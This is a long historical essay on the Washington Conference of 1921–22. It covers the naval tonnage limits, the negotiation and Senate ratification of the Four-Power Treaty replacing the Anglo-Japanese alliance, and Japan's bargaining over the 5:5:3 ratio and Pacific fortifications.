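# The Four-Power and Nine-Power treaties and the political settlement behind the Washington naval limits

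## The naval race and the Pacific disputes of 1921

Nine governments sent delegates to the Washington Conference, which met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. The United States called it to halt a race in warship building and to settle disputes over China and the Pacific. Its best-known agreement, the Five-Power Treaty, limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the heaviest gun-armed warships of the time) of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The delegates also signed political agreements. In the Four-Power Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands. In the Nine-Power Treaty, the other eight governments promised China that they would respect its independence and territory and compete for its trade on equal terms.

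Historians later named these treaties the "Washington system", and they still disagree about whether the negotiators saw them as a system. *Far Eastern questions* (Capistrano, 2022), a London School of Economics thesis that draws on British archives, argues that none of the treaties could have come about without the others. Capistrano is responding to Ian Nish, who held that British diplomats perceived no system at all. The disagreement matters because the naval limits remained in force for five years after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and then lapsed.

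### Three fleets that nobody wanted to pay for

In 1916, while Europe was at war, Congress approved an American building programme of ten battleships and six battlecruisers. By November 1921 the yards had finished one battleship and were working on the other fifteen ships, some of them over 80 per cent complete. Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), the printed text of the opening speeches, puts the money already spent on those fifteen at more than $330 million. President Woodrow Wilson had wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world", and he kept building after the armistice. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* attributes this to his belief that a country outside the League of Nations would have to arm for the next great-power war. The United States did not join the League, and Warren Harding, who succeeded Wilson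 in March 1921, at first meant to finish the ships too.

Japan's navy had its own target, the "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, all sixteen had to be less than eight years old, which committed Japan to replacing them indefinitely. The planners wanted a fleet strong enough to deter the Americans from crossing the Pacific, which would give Japan more freedom to act on the Asian mainland. The naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget.

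Britain had come out of the war with the strongest navy and did not want to lose that position. The Admiralty was preparing four new capital ships of nearly 50,000 tons each, at about £10 million apiece. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, his report to the New Zealand government as its delegate, Salmond (1922) attributed much of the cost to the Battle of Jutland, which had shown how much more protection ships needed against shells, torpedoes, mines and bombs. A battleship also began to go out of date as soon as a rival launched a better one, so the spending would not stop on its own.

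All three governments faced this bill in a slump. Britain's output fell by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and newspapers that normally backed the navy campaigned against "squandermania". Since 1919 the cabinet had required the services to budget as if there would be no great war for ten years, a policy known as the Ten Year Rule. Prime Minister David Lloyd George told colleagues in December 1920 that racing the United States would be the biggest decision since 1914, and he worried that the Americans might retaliate by demanding harsh terms on Britain's war debt. Japan's economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921, and its government was looking to Wall Street for loans. When the American invitation came, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had won approval for the eight-eight plan, admitted that Japan had no chance of carrying it out and that he wanted to scrap it.

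The United States could afford the naval race better than any other country, but faced political opposition at home. Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had fought American entry into the League, wanted to disprove Wilson's claim that staying out meant arming. Congress voted overwhelmingly for his resolution asking the president to negotiate cuts with Britain and Japan. Harding went along, but told a friendly journalist off the record that if the others refused, the United States would race in earnest. That threat gave the American delegation most of its leverage, though it is unclear how much construction Congress would have funded.

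Costlow concludes that the naval treaty merely ratified decisions the governments had already taken. That is close to right for Japan, given Katō's remark, but less so for the United States. According to Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's account in The National Interest, Harding felt "very strongly" about having his six battlecruisers. It was also hard to abandon half-built ships that had already cost $330 million without getting something in return from the other side. Charles Evans Hughes, Harding's secretary of state and the conference's chairman, explained in his opening speech that no navy could stop building alone, because one programme leads to another.

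### The quarrels behind the ships

The three governments wanted to end the naval race because of its cost, but cost does not explain why they had begun to arm against one another even though two of them were allies and all three had been on the winning side in 1918.

The Anglo-Japanese alliance was itself one of the grievances. Britain and Japan signed it in London on 30 January 1902, and its text opens with a shared interest in the independence of China and Korea and in equal commercial opportunity there (JACAR, *The Anglo-Japanese Alliance*, 1902). They replaced it on 12 August 1905 with an agreement that also covered India, and on 13 July 1911 they signed a revised version to last ten years. Under Article II of the 1911 version, an unprovoked attack on one ally's territorial rights or special interests obliged the other to "at once come to the assistance of its ally" and fight the war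 in common (FCDO, 1911).

The Anglo-Japanese alliance was originally directed against Russia and later against Germany. By 1921 neither country had a significant fleet in the Pacific, and Americans asking whom the alliance might still be used against would think first of the United States. American naval planners had to consider the possibility, however remote, of facing the British and Japanese fleets together, and even the 1916 building programme might not be enough against both.

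The British had anticipated this problem. According to the contemporary press report *Anglo-Japanese Treaty Revised*, Article IV of the 1911 agreement released an ally from fighting any country with which it had a general arbitration treaty, one that sent disputes to arbitrators. London had the United States in mind. But the US Senate amended the Anglo-American arbitration treaty of 1911 so heavily that it never took effect, and the British then had to argue that a weaker treaty of 1914, which provided only for commissions of inquiry, had the same effect. This did little to reassure Americans who distrusted the alliance. Salmond conceded that the alliance had outlived its purpose and attracted "suspicion and dislike", but added that Britain was reluctant to drop a partner of twenty years. The Four-Power Treaty eventually replaced the alliance.

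The war left Japan and the United States in dispute over islands in the Pacific. In 1914 Japan seized Germany's possessions north of the equator, the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands, and after the war it held them under a League of Nations mandate, a form of supervised administration. They lay across the sea route from Hawaii to the Philippines, then an American colony, and the American island of Guam was among them. The United States had no voice in handing out the mandates because it had not ratified the Treaty of Versailles. It still claimed a share in the decision, because Germany had given up its overseas possessions jointly to five victorious powers, including the United States. The sharpest dispute was over Yap, a small island in the Carolines where undersea telegraph cables met. Japan and the United States settled the matter in a 1922 convention, and its preamble, which the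 Habele Institute reproduces, rests on Germany's joint surrender of the islands to the five powers. Any of these islands, American or Japanese, could become a fortified base, so Article XIX of the naval treaty froze fortifications in the Pacific.

China was the oldest and hardest of the disputes. In the late 1890s foreign governments had established spheres of influence there, regions where one power claimed priority in railways, mines and trade. The United States had no sphere and feared being excluded from the others. Between September and November 1899 Secretary of State John Hay sent the powers his Open Door notes, which asked them to keep trade in their spheres open to all on equal terms. In July 1900 he sent them a circular supporting China's territorial and administrative integrity. These were diplomatic requests, and no treaty bound all the powers to them until 1922.

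Japan's wartime gains in China conflicted with the Open Door policy. Germany had obtained a ninety-nine-year lease on Jiaozhou Bay in Shandong province in 1898, with railway concessions. Japan conquered the territory in 1914 and stayed. The Treaty of Versailles transferred Germany's rights to Japan, so China refused to sign it. In January 1915 Japan had also presented China with the Twenty-One Demands, which included Chinese consent to any Japanese-German agreement on Shandong, longer leases and wider privileges in southern Manchuria and eastern Inner Mongolia, and, in the last group, Japanese advisers inside the Chinese government. After Japan issued an ultimatum in May, China accepted most of the demands, excluding the last group. The United States replied that it would not recognise any agreement that impaired its treaty rights, China's integrity or the Open Door, but it took no further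 action.

Japan returned Shandong to China under a separate treaty that the two countries negotiated at Washington, but it did not give up its position in Manchuria or the claims it had made there in 1915.

Japanese planners linked the China dispute to the battleships, since the fleet's task was to keep the United States away while Japan pursued its aims on the mainland. This link made the naval race dangerous as well as expensive. Salmond thought that competitive building created a constant risk of war, because a government that sees a dangerous rival growing stronger is tempted to strike before it is too late.

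### The tonnage figures

Hughes opened the conference with a complete plan that named individual ships, although the delegates had expected a speech of welcome. The United States, Britain and Japan would abandon their building programmes, scrap older ships, and lay down no new capital ships for ten years. The Associated Press (1921) counted 66 ships for scrapping, totalling 1,878,043 tons. Once replacement began, the American and British fleets would each be limited to 500,000 tons and the Japanese fleet to 300,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. Hughes left the French and Italian navies for later discussion.

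The treaty's final ceilings were higher than the opening figures. Article IV, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), sets 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Many later accounts miss this change. The U.S. Navy's history page and Costlow, for example, both give the opening figures as the treaty's.

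| Power | Hughes's ceiling, 12 November 1921 (tons) | Treaty ceiling, Article IV (tons) | Fleet kept under the treaty lists (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,000 | 525,000 | 500,650 |
| British Empire | 500,000 | 525,000 | 580,450 |
| Japan | 300,000 | 315,000 | 301,320 |
| France | left open | 175,000 | 221,170 |
| Italy | left open | 175,000 | 182,800 |

Hughes's plan would have scrapped the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. The treaty let Japan keep *Mutsu* and give up the older *Settsu*, and in exchange the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two new ones. This raised the limits without changing the ratio between them. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. Each country's total tonnage limit was an exact multiple of 35,000 tons, equal to fifteen full-sized ships each for the United States and Britain, nine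 for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

Article IV limits what the treaty calls replacement tonnage, so Britain, France and Italy could start above their ceilings and come down to them as they replaced old ships. Apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian building from 1927, no power could lay down a capital ship before November 1931. Salmond calculated that the British, American and Japanese fleets would reach their final sizes only in 1942, six years after the treaty could end.

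Ships below the capital class were largely exempt from the limits. Hughes had proposed totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the same 5:5:3 ratio. The British wanted to abolish submarines, and when that failed they refused any limit on the ships that hunted them. Their delegates pointed out that nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down some three thousand vessels off the British coast. Total aircraft carrier tonnage was capped separately, at 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 81,000 for Japan. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it liked.

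The treaty ran until at least 31 December 1936. Under Article XXIII, any power could end it on that date by giving two years' written notice. If none did, it would continue until two years after one of them gave notice. One power's notice ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet in conference within a year. Under Article XXI, a power that believed a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security could call the others to a conference, where they could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. The United States also had to arrange a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. Article XXII let a power at war suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended.

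These articles do not mention the Four-Power or the Nine-Power Treaty. A government that thought the political promises had failed could request a meeting under Article XXI, and its own opinion of its security was enough to require one. But it had no right to leave the naval treaty early for that reason.

### Committees and private talks

When the State Department first sounded out the other governments about a conference, on 8 July 1921, it told them that arms limitation was closely related to Pacific and Far Eastern problems. In November, Hughes told the delegates that some people wanted the Far Eastern questions settled before any talk of ships, and others wanted the reverse. He rejected both approaches and gave each subject its own committee, so that neither would hold up the other. He added that the Far Eastern talks were meant to support the naval agreement by removing sources of controversy.

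Delegates of the five naval powers sat on the committee for armaments, and delegates of all nine governments sat on the committee for the Pacific and the Far East. Salmond treated the Pacific and Far Eastern questions as secondary, a way of making naval limits easier to reach. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives the naval and Chinese questions equal weight, and notes that the United States, Britain and Japan dominated both.

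Delegates negotiated the most difficult agreements outside the conference's two committees. On 7 December 1921, for example, American and Japanese delegates met at the State Department with Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, to work on the four-power Pacific treaty. Chinese and Japanese delegates argued over Shandong in separate meetings, with American and British representatives present. In private talks with Hughes and Balfour over the ratio, Katō tied Japan's acceptance of it to the freeze on fortifications. The same few men therefore handled naval limits, the Pacific islands and China at the same time.

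The Four-Power Treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Japan, and the United States* (1921), and the naval treaty took effect the same day. The Nine-Power Treaty, the main treaty on China, took effect almost two years later because its last ratifications did not reach Washington until 5 August 1925, according to "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between The Nine Powers Concerning China* (1922).

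| Treaty | Parties | Subject | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Power Treaty | United States, British Empire, Japan, France | Pacific islands; consultation in disputes | 13 December 1921 (supplement 6 February 1922) | 17 August 1923 |
| Shandong Treaty | China, Japan | Return of the former German leasehold | 4 February 1922 | 2 June 1922 |
| Five-Power Treaty | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Capital ships, aircraft carriers, Pacific fortifications | 6 February 1922 | 17 August 1923 |
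| Submarine and gas treaty | The same five | Submarine attacks on merchant ships; poison gas | 6 February 1922 | Never (France did not ratify) |
| Nine-Power Treaty | The same five, with China, Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal | China's integrity and the Open Door | 6 February 1922 | 5 August 1925 |
| Chinese customs treaty | The same nine | China's customs tariff | 6 February 1922 | 5 August 1925 |

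## The Four-Power Treaty and the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance

The naval ratio allowed the United States the same capital-ship tonnage as Britain and two-thirds more than Japan. Washington could accept those limits if it expected to face the British and Japanese fleets separately. But in November 1921 Britain and Japan were still allies, and Hughes could not settle the tonnage without knowing what would become of their alliance.

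### The combined fleets

On paper, the Anglo-Japanese alliance determined whether the treaty ratio favoured the United States or left it heavily outnumbered. The final treaty's ceilings allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships, while Britain and Japan together were allowed 840,000. This was 1.6 times the American tonnage, or twenty-four full-sized ships against fifteen. The gap was wider in the first years, because the fleets kept in 1922 came to 500,650 American tons against a combined 881,770. If Britain stayed out of a Pacific war, the ceilings gave the United States an advantage over Japan of five to three.

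The cap also kept the United States from responding to this problem by trying to outbuild both Britain and Japan while the naval treaty was in force. The right to suspend the treaty in wartime would have helped little, because a battleship took years to build.

The British had a good reply, because they read the arbitration clause in the 1911 agreement as already excusing them from fighting the United States. A Foreign Office committee in January 1921 also treated relations with the United States as "the prime factor" in keeping world peace, according to Capistrano's thesis, which follows the drafting of the Four-Power Treaty through the British records. Papers prepared for the British delegation described an American-Japanese war as a calamity for British interests in the Far East. Even commentators in Tokyo recognised that Japan could not use the alliance against the United States, according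 to the American embassy's survey of the Japanese press in June 1920.

Americans could still worry that the alliance would help Japan in a war by keeping Britain neutral, and one aim of Balfour's first draft was to answer this complaint. Auckland Geddes, the British ambassador in Washington, warned in July 1921 that Americans would also read any continuation of the alliance as support for Japanese policy in China. He reported that Americans were coming to link naval disarmament with ending the alliance. A joint Anglo-Japanese war on the United States was very unlikely, but senators, who would have to approve any naval treaty, might not share the Foreign Office's confidence about that. Balfour told Lloyd George that the alliance's unpopularity would make a lasting naval agreement "extremely difficult to negotiate".

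### The Imperial Conference of 1921

Britain had been looking for a way out of the alliance for more than a year. The alliance did not fit easily with the Covenant of the League of Nations, which required members to give up obligations inconsistent with it. In July 1920 Britain and Japan jointly told the League that if they continued the alliance after July 1921, they would put it in a form "not inconsistent with the Covenant". Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, had chosen the wording to leave the alliance's future open. He hoped to draw the Americans into a three-power understanding but wanted to be able to keep the alliance if they refused.

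The Foreign Office committee unanimously recommended replacing the alliance, if possible, with a declaration of general principles by Britain, Japan and the United States, without commitments that the Senate would reject. If the Americans would not join, it recommended a revised alliance that complied with the Covenant. The cabinet was more cautious, and in May 1921 it favoured renewal unless the three-power agreement could be reached, because ministers trusted Japan's treaty commitments more than American goodwill. H. G. Parlett, a counsellor at the British embassy in Tokyo, had warned that without a definite promise of American co-operation, Britain could not risk leaving Japan "isolated & thus potentially an enemy".

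The prime ministers of Britain and the self-governing dominions discussed renewing the alliance at the Imperial Conference, which met in London from 20 June to 5 August 1921. Arthur Meighen of Canada opposed renewal because it would set the empire against the United States, Canada's neighbour. Billy Hughes of Australia and William Massey of New Zealand wanted to keep the alliance. Their countries lay within reach of the Japanese navy, and the United States had offered them no alternative protection. Australia feared that a break between Britain and Japan would expose it to a Pacific war.

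In Capistrano's account, the dominions remained divided over renewing the alliance but were open to a new agreement that included the United States, and the discussion made clear that Britain could not end the alliance until it had such an agreement. Jan Smuts of South Africa had called in his opening speech for a Pacific conference on naval limitation, which offered a place to negotiate one. Alexander gives Meighen too much credit in *The U.S. Stops the March to War* by writing that Canada convinced the delegates to oppose renewal.

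Britain had read the 1920 notice to the League as meaning that the alliance would lapse on 13 July 1921 unless the two governments modified it first. Japan thought the old agreement would stay in force so far as it was consistent with the Covenant. On 30 June the Lord Chancellor, Lord Birkenhead, decided that the alliance would not lapse automatically but would continue until one ally gave a year's notice. The dominions no longer had to choose between renewal and expiry within two weeks, but Britain could no longer let the alliance lapse and would have to end it deliberately and openly.

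Curzon had already begun to widen the American plan for naval talks. On 28 June he asked the American ambassador, George Harvey, whether a conference might consider the political and economic future of the Pacific as well as its navies. Harvey was enthusiastic, but his reports led officials in Washington to think that Britain was trying to take over the naval conference and force the United States into an understanding with Japan. The British therefore went to Washington determined to let the Americans appear to lead. The Senate had refused to ratify the Paris settlement, so the Committee of Imperial Defence, the cabinet's advisory body on strategy, instructed Balfour to seek treaties that would not be rejected in the same way.

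### Balfour's draft

Balfour sailed from Liverpool on 2 November and wrote two draft treaties during the voyage, one on China and the other a three-power agreement to replace the Anglo-Japanese alliance. He had no instructions to separate the two subjects. The alliance had covered both since 1902, and the Foreign Office expected its successor to do the same. Balfour thought that a security agreement among three governments would last longer if quarrels over Chinese railways and trade could not disturb it. He gave both drafts to Hughes on 11 November, the day before the conference opened, and did not send them to London until that day.

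He listed five aims for the three-power draft. It should let the Americans join without committing them to military operations, and end the alliance without hurting Japanese feelings. Britain should remain free to renew a defensive alliance if Germany or Russia again threatened Japan. The draft should also reassure Australia and New Zealand, and give American critics no grounds for claiming that Britain would have to stand aside in a quarrel between the United States and Japan.

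The draft had three articles. In the first, the parties promised to respect one another's territorial rights in the Pacific islands and the territories bordering the ocean, and to consult if another power threatened those rights. The second allowed any two of them to form a purely defensive military alliance if such a threat arose, provided they told the other party. The third replaced earlier treaties on the defence of territorial rights in the region.

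Balfour had Germany and Russia in mind when he wrote the second article, but he referred to a threat from "any other Power or combination of Powers". A suspicious senator could have read those words as including the United States, and concluded that the country would be permitting Britain and Japan to ally against it.

Historians disagree about why Balfour included the article. Akira Iriye, whose work in the 1960s popularised the idea of a Washington system, thought Balfour hoped to preserve the alliance's military side and that the Japanese removed the article in the face of American opposition. Capistrano argues that Balfour meant it to reassure Japan and was always ready to drop it. The sequence of events supports Capistrano on Balfour's readiness to drop it. Shidehara Kijūrō, Japan's ambassador in Washington and one of its delegates, took the article out before Hughes had commented on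 it, and Balfour called the change "very satisfactory". But Balfour had listed the freedom to renew the alliance as an aim separate from sparing Japanese feelings, and he raised the idea of a renewal clause again on 23 November. He seems to have wanted the option, though not enough to risk the treaty for it. Capistrano worked almost entirely from British archives because the pandemic closed the American and Japanese ones, so his evidence is strongest on what the British intended.

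### Shidehara's revision and the addition of France

For two weeks Balfour heard nothing from Hughes about the draft. He also had trouble reaching the Japanese. Prince Tokugawa Iesato, nominally their senior delegate, left diplomacy to Shidehara, who was ill in bed. Katō, who handled naval matters, visited Balfour on 19 November but exchanged only pleasantries. The useful conversations were between two lower-ranking officials, Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the British delegation, and Saburi Sadao, a counsellor at the Japanese embassy. The two had met at the Paris peace conference.

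Saburi told Hankey on 18 November that Japan would most like to renew the alliance but would welcome a three-power agreement if Britain preferred one, so long as the two countries remained as close as before. When Hankey asked what would happen if France wanted to join, Saburi was firmly against it. He later said that keeping the agreement to three powers mattered more to him than its contents.

On 23 November Balfour gave Katō the draft, and three days later Saburi brought back Shidehara's revision. Shidehara had removed the alliance article and added that if two of the parties quarrelled, they would invite the third to a joint conference. This changed the purpose of the agreement, because Balfour's draft dealt mainly with outside threats, while the most likely war in the Pacific was between two of the proposed signatories. Balfour altered the text slightly and let Saburi show it to Hughes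 the same day. Lodge and Elihu Root, another American delegate, brought Balfour a draft by Root, but Balfour gathered that they preferred the Japanese one.

Hughes called on Balfour on 28 November and asked for two changes. He wanted the treaty to cover only islands, so that it would not touch the Asian mainland or the dispute over Shandong. He also wanted to include France. He explained that some senators were hostile to Britain, and that a treaty that included France would look less like an enlarged Anglo-Japanese alliance. Balfour asked how he could then refuse Italy and the Netherlands. Hughes replied that Italy had no Pacific islands and that the Netherlands was not a naval power affected by the proposed limits.

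The British went along reluctantly. Curzon considered French membership "tolerable if required" to bring in the Americans, but expected it to reduce the agreement's value to Japan. Balfour's delegation had to put both changes to the Japanese, since Hughes thought an ally could best calm their worries about a weaker pact. Tokyo did not object to French membership, and Katō told Hughes so on 7 December. The French delegates received a formal approach only that evening, two days before the four delegations agreed on the final text.

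| | Balfour, 11 November | Shidehara, as Balfour amended it, 26 November | Final text, 9 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Britain, Japan, United States | The same three | The same three and France |
| Area | Pacific islands and bordering territories | Pacific Ocean and Far East | Islands in the Pacific |
| Dispute between parties | No separate procedure | Joint conference | Joint conference |
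| Threat from outside | Consultation; any two may form a defensive alliance | Communication about measures, joint or separate | Communication about measures, joint or separate |
| Earlier alliance | Superseded | Superseded | Ends once the four powers deposit their ratifications |

Capistrano uses this sequence to challenge the view that the end of the alliance was an American initiative. The British and Japanese wrote most of the treaty's substance, but they wrote it to suit the Senate, and the two changes that decided who and what the treaty covered came from Hughes. As mediator, Balfour gave the other two delegations a text that neither had to accept from the other. Hughes was pleased that the working draft came from the Japanese, because opponents could hardly attack it as an Anglo-American scheme.

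### What the four governments promised

Under Article I, the parties agree to respect one another's rights in their "insular possessions and insular dominions" in the Pacific region. If a dispute between any of them over a Pacific question involves those rights and is likely to disturb good relations, and diplomacy fails to settle it, they must invite the other parties to a joint conference to consider the whole subject. The article does not require the conference to reach a decision or the parties to accept its advice, and it provides no penalty for ignoring the result.

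If an outside power took aggressive action, Article II required the four governments to communicate "fully and frankly" to agree on the most effective measures, which they could take jointly or separately. The 1911 alliance had obliged each ally to fight for the other, but Article II required only consultation, so a government could join the discussion, decide to do nothing, and still comply with the treaty.

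Article III kept the treaty in force for ten years from the date it took effect, and after that until a party withdrew on twelve months' notice.

Under Article IV, the treaty would take effect when the governments deposited their ratifications in Washington, and the Anglo-Japanese agreement of 13 July 1911 would "thereupon" end. Hughes had added this clause. Balfour told Curzon that it was "ingenious", because senators who wanted to be rid of the old treaty would have to approve the new one. The clause also protected Britain and Japan. After the Senate's rejection of the Versailles Treaty, neither wanted to give up a working alliance for a new treaty that the Senate might also reject.

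If the Senate had rejected the Four-Power Treaty, the clause would have left the Anglo-Japanese alliance in force for the time being, and Britain would have lost the substitute it wanted before ending the alliance. Birkenhead's ruling still left either ally free to end it on a year's notice. But senators who disliked both agreements had to consider that voting against the Four-Power Treaty would prolong the alliance. It remained in force until 17 August 1923, eighteen months after the conference closed.

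The four governments signed on 13 December and attached a declaration with two qualifications. Salmond, who signed for New Zealand, explains both in his report. The treaty covered islands held under League mandate, but the American signature did not count as consent to the mandates, so the United States could still dispute Japan's title to the former German islands. The duty to confer also did not cover questions that international law left to a country's own jurisdiction, such as immigration. Japan resented the treatment of its emigrants in the United States and Australia, but it could not use Article I to bring that grievance before a conference.

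### Japan's home islands

The phrase "insular possessions and insular dominions" caused trouble almost at once. It covered Australia and New Zealand, as Balfour intended, because they were island dominions, but it could also cover Japan's main islands. Salmond states that the negotiators originally meant to include them, but Shidehara was already uneasy about this on 8 December, the day before the delegates agreed the text.

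Japan objected that including its home islands would make it unequal to the other powers. The treaty did not cover the continental United States, Britain or France, so if it covered Honshu, Japan would be the only one of the four whose home territory the treaty protected, as if it were a colony. Some Americans complained instead that the United States had undertaken to help defend Japan itself. On 20 December, Harding told reporters that he did not think the treaty included the home islands, and the White House had to correct him that evening.

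The negotiators then had to agree on wording to exclude the islands of Japan proper. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Shidehara* (1922), Shidehara brought Hughes a supplementary agreement on 14 January under which the treaty would "not be held to include" them. Hughes objected to the phrase. The version that the four governments signed on 6 February, printed as the U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States of America, the British Empire, France* (1922), instead lists the Japanese territories that the treaty does cover: Karafuto (the southern half of Sakhalin), Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and the mandated islands. The list omits the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu islands, although the naval treaty's freeze on fortifications applies to them.

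The Netherlands and Portugal had Pacific possessions but were not parties to the treaty. The Dutch East Indies were rich and poorly defended, and a promise among four larger powers to respect one another's islands might suggest that other countries' islands were less secure. In early February 1922 the four governments sent each country a note declaring that they would respect its island possessions in the region, as Article I promised among the signatories, but the notes did not include the right to a conference.

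### The fight in the Senate

Hughes had prepared for the Senate from the beginning. He arranged for Lodge, who had led the opposition to the Versailles Treaty, to present the new treaty to the conference on 10 December. In the speech as printed in the Directory and Chronicle's *Washington Conference Resolutions* (1927), Lodge told the delegates that the agreement did not provide for the use of force and relied on the signatories' good faith and on their consulting one another before they acted.

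Critics did not believe that this was all. They included Borah, whose resolution had pushed Harding into the naval talks, and Hiram Johnson of California, another Republican who had fought the League. Citing Article II, they argued that four great powers would not agree to confer about the most effective measures, "jointly or separately", unless they expected to take some. If the other three decided on force, the critics said, the United States would have a moral obligation to join them, though not a legal one. Lodge himself had made nearly the same argument against Article 10 of the League Covenant, under which members undertook to preserve one another's territory against external aggression. The critics also complained that a few men had drafted the treaty in private, outside the conference's committees.

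Others had also taken the Four-Power Treaty for an alliance. The Directory and Chronicle, a Hong Kong business handbook, printed the text Lodge had read out in its *Washington Conference Resolutions, 1921* (1922) and gave it the heading "The Quadruple Alliance".

Lodge had the stronger argument about the text. Article 10 required its signatories to preserve territory, while Article II of the new treaty required only communication. The critics' point about moral obligation was harder to dismiss, because governments sign consultation clauses in the hope that others will expect them to act together. But that hope could not bind Congress, and the treaty's supporters accepted a Senate reservation stating that the United States understood the treaty to involve no commitment to armed force, no alliance and no obligation to join in any defence.

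On 24 March 1922 the Senate consented to the Four-Power Treaty by 67 votes to 27. Consent required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 63, so five changed votes would have defeated the treaty. Three days later the Senate consented to the supplementary agreement on the home islands. It approved the naval treaty on 29 March by 74 votes to 1.

Almost every senator accepted the limits on battleships, but more than a quarter of those voting rejected the Four-Power Treaty, the political agreement that accompanied the limits. It was the part of the settlement most likely to fail in the Senate. Its margin might have been smaller without the agreement on Shandong, which Lodge and Root had told Balfour would be necessary for American acceptance.

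### What Japan gave up

Japan lost its only promise of armed help from another great power. That promise had less practical value by 1921, since the old enemies were gone from the Pacific and Britain would not fight the United States. The American embassy's 1920 press survey had found a feeling in Japan that the alliance was now of "little material value". It also found some support for including the Americans, on the grounds that a broader agreement might be better than an "emasculated" alliance with Britain alone.

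The larger loss was in standing. Frank Ashton-Gwatkin of the Foreign Office's Far Eastern department wrote before the conference that the alliance had openly recognized Japan as the equal of the European powers and protected it from isolation. He thought this also helped Britain, because an ally that valued the connection would listen to British advice. Although the alliance alarmed the Americans, it also restrained Japan. The Four-Power Treaty, which did not oblige its members to help one another, could preserve the recognition but gave Britain much less influence over Japan.

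In return, Japan gained a seat at any conference on the Pacific islands, and the United States promised by treaty to consult it about threats to them. The two governments had made each other a similar promise about the Pacific in the Root-Takahira Agreement of 1908, but that was only an exchange of notes, without the Senate's consent. The prospect of the treaty also gave Katō something to show his government when he asked it to accept the lower naval ratio. Hughes had confined the treaty to islands for his own reasons, but leaving out the Asian mainland also suited Tokyo. The historian Hattori finds that the cabinet of Hara Takashi, in office until just before the conference, was ready to endorse general principles such as the open door but wanted to keep concrete disputes over Japan's existing interests out of the discussion. Because the treaty covered only islands, it did not apply when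 Japan seized Manchuria ten years later.

The Japanese delegates were pleased at the time. Tokugawa was enthusiastic about Balfour's original draft, and Saburi thought a three-power understanding combined with naval limits would make peace in the Pacific "absolutely assured". The opposition in Tokyo was less impressed. New Zealand's Taranaki Daily News reported in *Far East Question* (1921) that one leader at a party meeting on 21 December asked whether the Western powers meant to use the treaty as a wedge into Far Eastern affairs. Other speakers saw the conference as a threat to Japan's special position in the region.

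When the conference heard the text on 10 December, Balfour, who had helped to create the alliance twenty years earlier, said that two nations that had fought a great war side by side could not simply "take off their hats to one another and politely part". He argued that keeping the alliance would be misunderstood in America and ending it would be misunderstood in Japan, so the only solution was to merge it into something that included everyone concerned. He had managed that without an open quarrel. Salmond called the outcome a treaty of "harmonious consultation and co-operation", which accurately described the text. But Parlett had warned against leaving Japan isolated without a definite promise of American co-operation, and the Senate's reservation showed how little the United States had promised.

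## The freeze on Pacific fortifications and Japan's acceptance of the ratio

Katō Tomosaburō wanted more than the Four-Power Treaty in return for accepting a smaller fleet. He also wanted the United States to stop building bases in the western Pacific, and he wanted Japan to keep the battleship *Mutsu*. By 15 December 1921 he had most of what he asked for, and Japan had accepted the American ratio. This was the clearest case at the Washington conference of a government accepting a lower tonnage limit in return for something other than ships.

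### Sixty or seventy per cent

Japan's naval planners wanted a battle fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as the American one, while American planners, according to The National Interest, insisted on no more than 60. Katō was vaguer in public, announcing in November that Japan's geographical position entitled it to "slightly greater than 60 percent" of the larger navies' general tonnage, and that it might want near-equality in strictly defensive ships.

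Hughes replied in a telegram to Charles Warren, the American ambassador in Tokyo, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He told Warren to press the Japanese government not to insist on changing a ratio that Washington regarded as "essential". Hughes denied that he had chosen Japan's ratio himself. He said he had measured the existing fleets, counting the work already done on unfinished ships. By that measure, he said, Japan's share was nearer 50 per cent than 60, and he had raised it to be generous. He wrote that if governments argued instead from what each thought it needed, they would return to competitive building.

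This argument depended on whether unfinished ships counted. Naval officers from the three countries met to check the figures. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes told the French ambassador, Jules Jusserand, on 5 December that the officers had found no important difference in the numbers but disagreed about whether to include ships under construction. The United States had been working on fifteen capital ships in November, so it stood to gain a great deal from including them. A Japanese officer could reply that a half-built ship cannot fight, and that counting it rewarded the country with the most money.

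| | Japan at 60 per cent | Japan at 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese ceiling, with the American ceiling at 525,000 tons | 315,000 tons | 367,500 tons |
| Japanese ships of 35,000 tons, against fifteen American | 9 | 10.5 |
| American fleet as a multiple of the Japanese | 1.67 | 1.43 |

Under the final ceilings, the disputed difference between 60 and 70 per cent of American tonnage was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest permitted size. It mattered to Japanese planners because they believed a fleet attacking across an ocean needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would exceed that margin if Japan had 60 per cent of its tonnage and fall just short if Japan had 70. At two-thirds, the American fleet would have exactly one and a half times Japan's strength, so the demand for 70 per cent included a small reserve.

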